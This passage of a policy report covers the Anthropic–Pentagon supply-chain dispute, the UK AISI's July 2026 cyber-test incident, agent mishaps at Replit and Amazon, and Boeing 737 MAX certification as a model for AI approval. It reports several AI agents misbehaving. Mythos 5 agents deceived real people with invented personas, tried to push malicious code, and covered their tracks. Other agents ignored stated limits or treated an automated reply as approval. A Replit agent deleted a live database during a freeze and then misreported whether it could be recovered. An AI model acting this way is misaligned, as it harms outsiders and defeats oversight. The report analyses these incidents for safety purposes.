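The majority agreed with Lin that words such as "adversary" and "subvert" in section 3252 suggest hostile intent, and accepted that she had reasonably found none. But it read section 4713 as requiring no such intent. The same company can therefore be a supply chain risk under section 4713 but not under section 3252.

That explanation does not cover free speech, where the two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI since its founding, and the department had still given it a contract. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published a long essay about those limits in January 2026, and the department acted only after he refused the contract term. Lin emphasized that the punishment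 came the day after a public statement and that its language attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology".

The courts may have differed partly because they reviewed different actions. The majority considered only the exclusion under section 4713, while Lin also reviewed the president's order and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. The refused contract term explains well why the department stopped buying Claude. Lin's account better fits Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, which the refused term does not explain.

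For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. Contractors still don't know exactly what the exclusion covers. Steptoe noted on 19 October that the department had not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly. National Law Review asks whether it covers a contractor's accounting software that runs on Claude.

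The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a threat either. Lin cites news reports from April that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. She found no evidence explaining why the government would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, with either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also says that Hegseth bypassed the law's protections for suppliers, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the judges ignored direct evidence of retaliation. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports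 that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request a week later. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. As of early December, the court does not appear to have acted on the petition.

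### What commanders need and what developers know

A commander has to know before a mission whether a tool will work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained AI models shutting down and causing important operations to fail. The Patriot units in Iraq faced a similar problem after they lost the authority to fire on their own. A refusal by Claude during an attack could lead to deaths, even if such a refusal would usually be reasonable.

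Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues that the danger does not depend on the vendor having bad intentions. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he says that a vendor creates operational uncertainty simply by reserving control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. Another argument for the government's side is that voters can replace a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can easily hold a software company's executives to account for limiting what the military does.

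Anthropic's best argument is that it knows things about Claude that the department does not. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failures. A developer tests a model throughout training, while a customer sees the finished product. If a drug company knew a medicine was unsafe for children, few people would want a hospital to make it delete the warning. Deleting Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous warfare would allow that use under the contract without making Claude any more reliable at choosing targets.

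This argument supports a limit that lasts only as long as the weakness does. The two sides could have agreed on a test for a particular autonomous task and ended Anthropic's prohibition on that task once Claude passed. The department already tests each new model before approving it, so it could have built on those tests. But it would have had to accept that a lawful use could stay prohibited until the tests were finished.

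Testing cannot settle the dispute over surveillance in the same way. It could show whether Claude collects more than its user intended, but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance itself, which a more capable model would make more effective. Congress should decide whether the government may do it. Until then, it is reasonable for a company to decline to sell its product for that purpose and for the department to buy from someone else.

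The department's worry about sudden refusals should also be addressed mainly through testing. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and Katsas said the model was still unpredictable. Both descriptions would apply equally well if Anthropic had signed. To find out when Claude refuses, the department has to test the version it plans to use on the tasks it plans to assign. The CDC's experience shows how much the choice of version can matter.

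### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. One of them was OpenAI, which announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The record Lin describes does not include OpenAI's contract, so it allows only a partial comparison. Lin does discuss a leaked memo in which Amodei told his staff that OpenAI and the department had agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". His description needs independent support, because he was writing about a rival on the day his own company lost the government's business.

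OpenAI's layer does little to prevent the uses Anthropic was worried about unless it can block requests. If it can, it creates the same kind of uncertainty that the department objected to in Claude, though the department may find this easier to accept from a company that has agreed to its terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic's view.

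Hegseth's January instruction applies to the department's AI contracts but not to those of other federal agencies. A developer that wants the department's business has little choice but to accept "any lawful use." A developer that accepts can still warn that its model is unfit for some lawful task, but it can no longer forbid the task. For each model it installs, the department then has to find out for itself which lawful uses the model cannot handle.

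## The AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026: models run without their usual safeguards

Testers often switch off some of an AI model's safeguards to find out what it can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did this in July 2026 with models from several developers. It asked them to break into a simulated computer network, and in 10 of 122 test runs, models took action against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI decided how to set up the tests and ran them, so it was both deployer and operator. Anthropic and OpenAI had developed the two models that acted against real targets.

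### Why testers remove safeguards

Companies usually release their strongest models with cyber classifiers, which are filters that detect and block hacking attempts. If a classifier stops a test, the tester learns that the classifier works, but not whether the model could have carried out the attack. A government also needs to know whether it could, because criminals may find a way around the classifier. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that developers let the institute, as a trusted testing partner, turn the classifiers off so that it can measure the most a model can do.

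With the classifiers off, a model still has its training to avoid harmful actions. AISI relied on that training and didn't tell the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary.

### Stated limits and enforced limits

An AI agent's permissions are the limits that the software around it sets on which files it can change, which programs and accounts it can use, and which other computers it can reach. A deployer can instruct an agent to stay on a practice network, and the model will usually comply. The deployer can also block every connection to other networks, so that any attempt to leave fails. Tesla's "soft" and "hard" constraints differed in the same way, although there a human driver could ignore the soft ones.

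A deployer can also wrongly assume that a stated limit is enforced. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by one of its partners. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

AISI deliberately left internet access on because blocking it can make a test underestimate what the model could do. Real attackers use the internet, and an agent may need it to download tools.

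### Ten runs out of 122

The agents had to find a protected piece of data on a practice network. AISI was comparing a new practice network with an existing one, and ran seven models on the two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs that went out of bounds, and AISI's figures supply the rest:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Separate actions |
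|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and material it had left behind.

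The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that several cases came close to it and that harm was avoided because people were careful.

The behavior began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began checking the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious code and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. Such monitoring might have caught the behavior days earlier.

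AISI had approved both settings itself, whereas in New Orleans someone switched on a mode that the responsible organization had ruled out. AISI describes the settings as standard practice and names no individual who signed off on either. But it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It concedes that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved, a lag that Leveson would call asynchronous evolution.

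AISI also gave the agents an internet connection so they could download tools, but the connection let them reach anyone online, which AISI had not intended. In a number of runs, a mistake in the task's instructions led the agent to conclude wrongly that the challenge could not be solved within the rules. That may have encouraged it to look elsewhere, but it cannot fully explain the behavior, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

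### The developers blamed the setup

Anthropic said that AISI had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with no specific restrictions on how they should use the internet (Liu and Gold, 2026, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*). Anthropic added that the setup did not reflect its production models, and OpenAI said that the test conditions did not represent everyday use, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber (*Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*).

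These statements are accurate, and AISI agrees that its choices partly enabled what happened. But other models attempted the same challenge and stayed within bounds. Some of them may not have been able to do what Mythos 5 did, so the table alone is weak evidence about the model's character. Anthropic made a better comparison by restarting several models from the same point in the original run, and the results differed greatly by model. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of these replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

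### AISI's October analysis

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If a lack of information was the only problem, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026).

An agent on a long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and reworded parts that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the responses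 to its actions, or asked it about the situation. Nothing it did in these experiments reached the real internet.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When they also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs.

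An explicit prohibition therefore had a large effect, and AISI should have included one in July. But an agent that ignores its instructions in 12 percent of runs should not have an open connection to strangers' computers. The prohibition might have worked better if it had been in the task's original instructions, where a deployer would normally put it.

Most of the other models also had a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person. This result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in Mythos 5 and two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

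The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often cited a file in the project meant for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes argued that dates in 2026 showed the environment was artificial, but 2026 was the current year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favored continuing. Less capable Claude models made such arguments less often, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

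Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suggest that Anthropic's training may have rewarded reasoning, sound or not, that let the model finish its task. The guess is plausible, but they had no detailed information about the training. They also relied on the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reveal what drove its behavior.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the problem went beyond Mythos 5:

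| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
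| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops only at practical obstacles may go further as it gets better at overcoming them. The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also recognized far more often that they might be in an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell whether the models had improved or had become better at spotting the test. GPT-6 Astra's result has a different weakness, because in 89 percent of its runs its reasoning correctly described the responses it was getting in the simulation as fabricated.

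In an earlier AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra also did not always stay within stated limits. AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but the model still occasionally completed an attack on an outside target, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgment. Nobody with the authority to approve an attack had done so, but the model sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

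### Who was responsible

AISI was responsible if its setup caused the incident, and it could prevent a repeat by changing its settings. If the model's training was the cause, Anthropic has to fix the model, because no deployer can retrain it.

The setup and the training both caused the July attacks. The setup determined whom the agent could reach, and the training strongly affected what it did once it could reach them. AISI could have prevented the attacks by allowing connections only to the sites the agents needed, even if it knew nothing about Mythos 5's training. AISI (2026) accepts this and writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

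Anthropic is still responsible for the model, because the fault would carry over to other settings. A company that uses Mythos 5 for long tasks with the classifiers on would also rely on it to stay within its instructions, since the classifiers check only for certain kinds of harm. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behavior immediately, but conceded "wider issues with the model's conduct in evaluation settings".

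The claim that Anthropic would have caught it calls for caution. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, a monitor that reviews records afterward would probably have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look legitimate. That was a separate incident, and Anthropic may have other systems that would have worked in this one. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an independent evaluation organization, for its own review.

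### Replit and Amazon: too much power over live systems

Two earlier commercial cases involved no attack on outsiders. In both, an agent damaged a system that its own deployer depended on.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts on X, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

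The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent had permission to change the live database throughout. Lemkin complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze. In response, Masad introduced automatic separation of the development and live databases, and he promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making any. With the databases separated, a similar mistake during development would damage only test data.

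In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 had followed changes made by Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Engineers had let Kiro work on a live system, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in part of mainland China.

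Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. The company said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It described this as a misconfigured access setting that could have caused the same trouble with any tool, or without one. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems.

Amazon is right that the access setting was at fault, and its remedy addressed that. But its reply does not show that the choice of tool was irrelevant. Companies give experienced engineers broad permissions partly because they trust them not to delete a working system to fix a smaller problem. An agent acting through an engineer's account gets those permissions but may lack the engineer's judgment, so an access setting that is reasonable for the engineer may be too broad for the agent.

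The two deployers had made different mistakes. Lemkin knew what he wanted to forbid but could only instruct the AI not to do it, while Amazon had technical controls but had set them too loosely. Lemkin needed Replit, the product's developer, to fix the problem. Amazon was both developer and deployer, so it could change its own settings.

### What changed after the incident

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and promised to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests while they run, and review how it designs them. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most testing. Staff must now justify internet access for a test instead of granting it by default.

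According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. This would give the developer a say in settings that AISI had treated as its own decision. A developer may know of risks in a new model that the tester does not, but it also has a commercial interest in a mild test, so a government tester should keep the final decision.

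In October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and test highly capable agents, described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Operators should give an agent access only to what its task requires and let it connect only to approved addresses. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a test starts or resumes, which would mean that a named person had approved the setup. After an incident, operators should check that monitors and shutdown controls work before they restart an agent.

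The UK government plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Ministers have yet to settle many of the details.

### Models in use inside AI companies

AISI stresses that the versions it tested are not on sale. But AI companies use and test their own models before release, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development.

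Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" for some models inside the companies. He adds in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) that these models may not have had much safety testing, and that running them with cyber safeguards off was "potentially a factor" in recent incidents. Chan did not name a specific case, and nobody has published a count of how often companies run models this way.

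The companies' disclosures support part of his warning. Anthropic's models were running without the classifiers and monitoring used on the public versions when they broke into three organizations' systems during tests. OpenAI's agents were running with what the company calls "reduced safeguards" when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing.

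Those incidents happened during tests, where companies have a reason to switch classifiers off. That reason doesn't apply when employees use an unreleased model for ordinary work, such as writing the company's software. There the agent may have access to valuable internal systems, and its mistakes could do more damage than on a practice network. Chan also worries that the safety tests companies publish before a release may not match how they have been using the model. Outsiders can do little to check this unless a company lets independent evaluators work inside it.

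## Aviation: separate approval for the aircraft and for each way of flying it

AISI decided for itself to run models with some safeguards off, but an airline has much less freedom. Its aircraft may be able to land themselves in fog, but the airline cannot use that ability until a regulator has approved the practice, the pilots have trained for it and the airport has suitable equipment. This is close to mode authorization, a rule that each operating mode needs its own recorded approval before anyone switches it on. This approval system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

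### The layers of approval

Passenger flights need several permissions:

| Permission | Who or what it covers | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | A design | The design meets safety standards |
| Airworthiness certificate | One aircraft | This aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly |
| Air operator certificate | An airline | The airline has the staff, training, maintenance and procedures to carry passengers |
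| Specific approval | One kind of operation by that airline | The airline may, for example, land in very low visibility or fly far from any airport |

The manufacturer is the developer, the airline is the deployer and the pilots are the operators. European rules call permission to fly in a particular way a "specific approval", while American regulators put most of these permissions in a document called the operations specifications. A regulator can withdraw one permission, such as the one to land in fog, and let the airline keep flying in better weather.

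### Landing in fog

Pilots normally have to see the runway before they land. At the decision height, they must abandon the landing unless they can see enough of the runway or its lights. A second limit is the runway visual range, the distance a pilot can see along the runway, which instruments beside it measure. International standards sort precision landings by these two figures:

| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
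|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or higher | At least 550 meters |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | At least 300 meters |
| III | Below 100 feet, or none | Below 300 meters |

An airliner lands at roughly 140 knots, or 72 meters per second. If the visual range is 75 meters, about the lowest that European airlines use, the pilots can see only one second ahead, so the autopilot has to land the aircraft.

Manufacturers must show that the autopilot can land the aircraft in a range of winds and at different weights. American guidance allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway. Nobody can fly enough test landings to measure that, so manufacturers simulate them and use real flights to check the simulation. They must also show what happens after a failure. A "fail-passive" system disconnects without upsetting the aircraft, and the pilots take over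 or climb away. A "fail-operational" system has enough spare equipment to finish the landing after one failure. The flight manual records the result, and often adds that meeting the technical standard is not permission to make such landings.

To get that permission, the airline has to set up maintenance, training and reporting for low-visibility landings. Under American guidance, an airline new to a system should normally complete at least 100 successful automatic landings in ordinary service. These landings resemble Mass General Brigham's silent run of the sepsis model, since the pilots can see the runway and correct an error.

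The pilots practice these landings in a simulator, including landings where something fails, and are tested regularly. The airport needs accurate radio beams to guide the aircraft, closely spaced runway lights and backup power. Its controllers keep vehicles and other aircraft away from the antennas, because large metal objects can distort the beams. They also leave more space between arrivals, so fewer flights can land.

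During the approach, a display shows what the automatic landing system can currently do. On many Boeing airliners, "LAND 3" means it can complete the landing after a failure, and "LAND 2" means it has less redundancy. The pilots compare the display with the weather and their airline's limits. The officer who raised the Patriot launchers in 2003 could have benefited from a similar display.

If the system loses some redundancy high on the approach, the pilots may continue only if the visibility meets stricter limits. Otherwise they climb away and try again later or go to another airport. Below a set "alert height", often 100 feet (about ten seconds from the ground) or 200 feet, a fail-operational system completes the landing despite a single failure.

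A fault in the runway lights or radio beams can also raise the limits, and controllers report the fault to the crew. If the fault is in the aircraft, the crew records it after landing. The aircraft can then lose its approval to land in fog until maintenance staff restore it, but it can still carry passengers in clear weather.

### Departing with broken equipment

Airliners often take off with something not working. The minimum equipment list states which items may be inoperative in flight and under what conditions. The regulator approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline writes its own version, which may be stricter but not looser.

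An entry may require mechanics to disconnect and label the faulty part, or pilots to follow an extra procedure. It may also rule out certain operations, so a flight with a faulty autopilot channel can depart for a clear airport but not for one in fog. Most entries set a repair deadline, commonly 3, 10 or 120 days in the United States. The list applies before departure. If something fails in the air, the pilots use emergency checklists instead.

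Uber had no such list for its test cars. With one, the company would have had to set a deadline for restoring Volvo's braking and write down what compensated for it in the meantime. "An attentive operator" would have been a weak entry because there was only one person in the car. But a list does not guarantee that its conditions are adequate, and adequate conditions are harder to write for several faults at once.

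### How MCAS gained authority

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software that followed fixed rules. The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which made its nose pitch up in a tight, high-speed turn. Test pilots fly this turn to show that an aircraft meets the standards, but passengers do not normally experience it. MCAS pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail.

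Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote using Boeing's internal records. MCAS had also worked only between about 60 and 80 percent of the speed of sound, but Boeing extended the range down to 20 percent, which covered flight just after takeoff.

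The change made safety depend much more on how quickly the pilots reacted. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA (the US Federal Aviation Administration), NASA and nine foreign regulators, gives the stabilizer's speed under MCAS as 0.27 degrees per second. It also reports an assumption that pilots would respond to a faulty activation within four seconds. If both versions moved the stabilizer at that speed, a single activation would have these effects:

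| | Original limit | Revised limit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum movement | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Time to reach it | 2.2 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Movement after 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| Movement after 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The reviewers found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and they cited research in which airline pilots took substantially longer. In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing never told the FAA, and no specific rule required it to.

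MCAS also relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. These sensors measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor in use wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018. An earlier version, on a US Air Force tanker, used at least two sensors and acted only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the controls.

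The original description of MCAS also made the system seem more limited than it was. Boeing designed it to act only at a high angle of attack, but the software relied on a single sensor to measure that angle, so a bad reading could make it act in ordinary flight.

### Approvals based on an old description

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) with Boeing explains that two groups at the FAA had to approve different things. One decided whether the aircraft met safety standards. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots of the previous 737 needed and which systems the airlines' manuals had to cover.

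Boeing wanted the second group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours. Simulator training would have cost airlines much more and made the MAX less attractive. In 2015 Boeing told the group that MCAS operated only in the high-speed turn.

On 30 March 2016 Boeing's program leaders approved the stronger version of MCAS. About three hours later, the company's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

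In November, the chief technical pilot saw MCAS working at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A week later Boeing again asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group to delete MCAS from its training report, saying that it operated outside normal flight. The group agreed and required only Level B training. Boeing later admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department that two employees had conspired to deceive the group, but a jury acquitted the pilot of fraud in 2022.

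According to the agreement, Boeing told FAA staff responsible for airworthiness about the wider speed range. But a 2020 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, quoted by Courthouse News, found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change while certification engineers said they did not. The joint review found that the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment still described the old version. Some of the final flight tests in late 2016 used the older, weaker software, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

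Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name and called it new, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in flight tests. Even if all of this is true, it would not have corrected the training decision unless someone told the Aircraft Evaluation Group about the expansion. The training approval covered the 2015 version of MCAS, but airlines received the 2016 version, and their pilots' manuals described neither.

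*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a later audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so rule-breaking alone does not explain the problem. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, so company employees did much of the checking on the agency's behalf. Delegation gave the FAA access to expertise it lacked, but also made it depend on Boeing to point out what was important.

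Another gap was that the rules for modified aircraft required checks only of each change and the parts it affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so they were not reviewed again. But MCAS depended on them, which made a wrong reading far more dangerous. The joint review recommended that certification also examine anything that affects a change.

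### An alert that most aircraft lacked

Boeing meant every MAX to warn pilots if the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. But the software showed this alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, and fewer than 20 percent of the MAX aircraft delivered before the first crash had one.

Boeing blamed its software supplier, although its own test in July 2015 had missed the problem. Boeing found the fault in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA then agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. The company wrote a notice for airlines but did not send it, and a year later it gave Lion Air a manual that described a working alert.

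Boeing had expanded MCAS beyond the description that the training group approved. The alert, by contrast, was a safeguard in the approved design that was missing from the aircraft in service. An airline cannot apply its minimum equipment list to a safeguard that it wrongly believes is working.

Boeing said the missing alert did not reduce safety. The FAA agreed that its safety rules had not required one. But its acting administrator, Dan Elwell, told the House committee that once the alert was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft. That rule is sensible even for a minor feature, because other people may rely on the feature without asking the manufacturer.

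A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, so it might not have prevented either crash. But the Lion Air jet had the same miscalibrated sensor on its previous flight, to Jakarta, and an alert then might have led mechanics to find the fault before the aircraft took off again.

### The disclosure duties of 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Section 105, now part of *49 U.S.C. Chapter 447*, requires manufacturers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. They must explain what the system does and how it can fail, and submit their safety assessments. Pilots' manuals must describe such systems and what to do when they malfunction. A manufacturer that knowingly withholds the information faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

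The FAA proposed a rule to carry out the section and expected it to add little cost, because manufacturers already submit much of the information. They would now also have to identify which information is critical to safety. This matters because, according to the joint review, details of MCAS were scattered across several documents and reached disconnected groups.

The duty to disclose does not ensure that one FAA office passes the information to another. The inspector general recommended formal procedures for the Aircraft Evaluation Group's part in certification, including written records of what the group approves. That recommendation is one of two from the audit still listed as open. The other is for the FAA to update the rule for modified aircraft.

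### Approving machine learning

MCAS did what its programmers had specified, and the approvals still went wrong. With a learned system, regulators also have to judge behavior that nobody specified. In November 2025 the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the rules cover AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them in a team (Level 2), but not more autonomous systems (Level 3). The rules are generic, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to adapt them to each area of aviation.

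In a 2026 paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that an AI system works safely within its "declared operational domain". It also calls for controls on training data, checks on the system's configuration and monitoring of its performance. This would make the limits on use part of the approval, whereas Tesla stated such limits in a manual and let drivers ignore them. But MCAS shows that a system also needs a reliable way to detect whether it is inside its domain. For a learned system, this may require sensors or checks that do not depend on the model.

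The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterward. The first kind fits the existing approach fairly well, because a regulator can test and approve a fixed version. A system that keeps learning could soon behave differently from the version the regulator tested.

### What transfers to AI

Aviation's safety record is a good reason to study its methods. The joint review put the worldwide rate in 2019 at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, averaged over five years. It credited certification with a major role in that record, though the effect of layered approvals is hard to separate from that of better engines, training and accident investigation.

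Several features of aviation would be hard to reproduce for AI. Aircraft designs change slowly, and the MAX was based on the 737, first certified in 1967. AI developers often replace a model within months. By October 2026, AISI was comparing Mythos 5 with its successor, Mythos 5.1. If each version had to complete the equivalent of 100 landings, some would be obsolete before they were approved. Automated tests could be much faster, but they would miss problems that appear only in real use.

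Aviation regulators also deal with relatively few airlines, each with trained crews. AI regulators could realistically ask hospitals to test a sepsis model before using it, but they could not inspect everyone who runs a coding agent. For widely used products, the software would have to enforce most limits. Separate approval makes more sense for the few modes that can do serious damage, such as letting an agent change a live database without a person's approval.

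An automatic landing system can compare several redundant channels and disconnect one that disagrees, but this check is less useful for copies of the same AI model. Given the same information, the copies are likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

The minimum equipment list would be easier to adapt. An entry for AISI's July tests could have let staff turn off the classifiers for up to a week, but only after they had limited the agents' connections to approved sites and arranged for someone to watch the runs. A new model would have needed a new entry.

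Strict approval can also encourage developers to make changes look smaller than they are. According to the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, emphasizing MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". Employees planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An AI company that needed approval for every new model would have a similar reason to call one an update.

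Regulators could reduce this problem by basing reviews on what a system can do, whatever its developer calls it. For MCAS, they could have required a review whenever the maximum stabilizer movement increased. For an AI agent, they could require one whenever the agent gets new access to a live system or a human approval step is removed. Developers would still have to report such changes honestly, but they would have less room to argue about whether a change was significant.

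## The EU AI Act: dividing duties between maker and user

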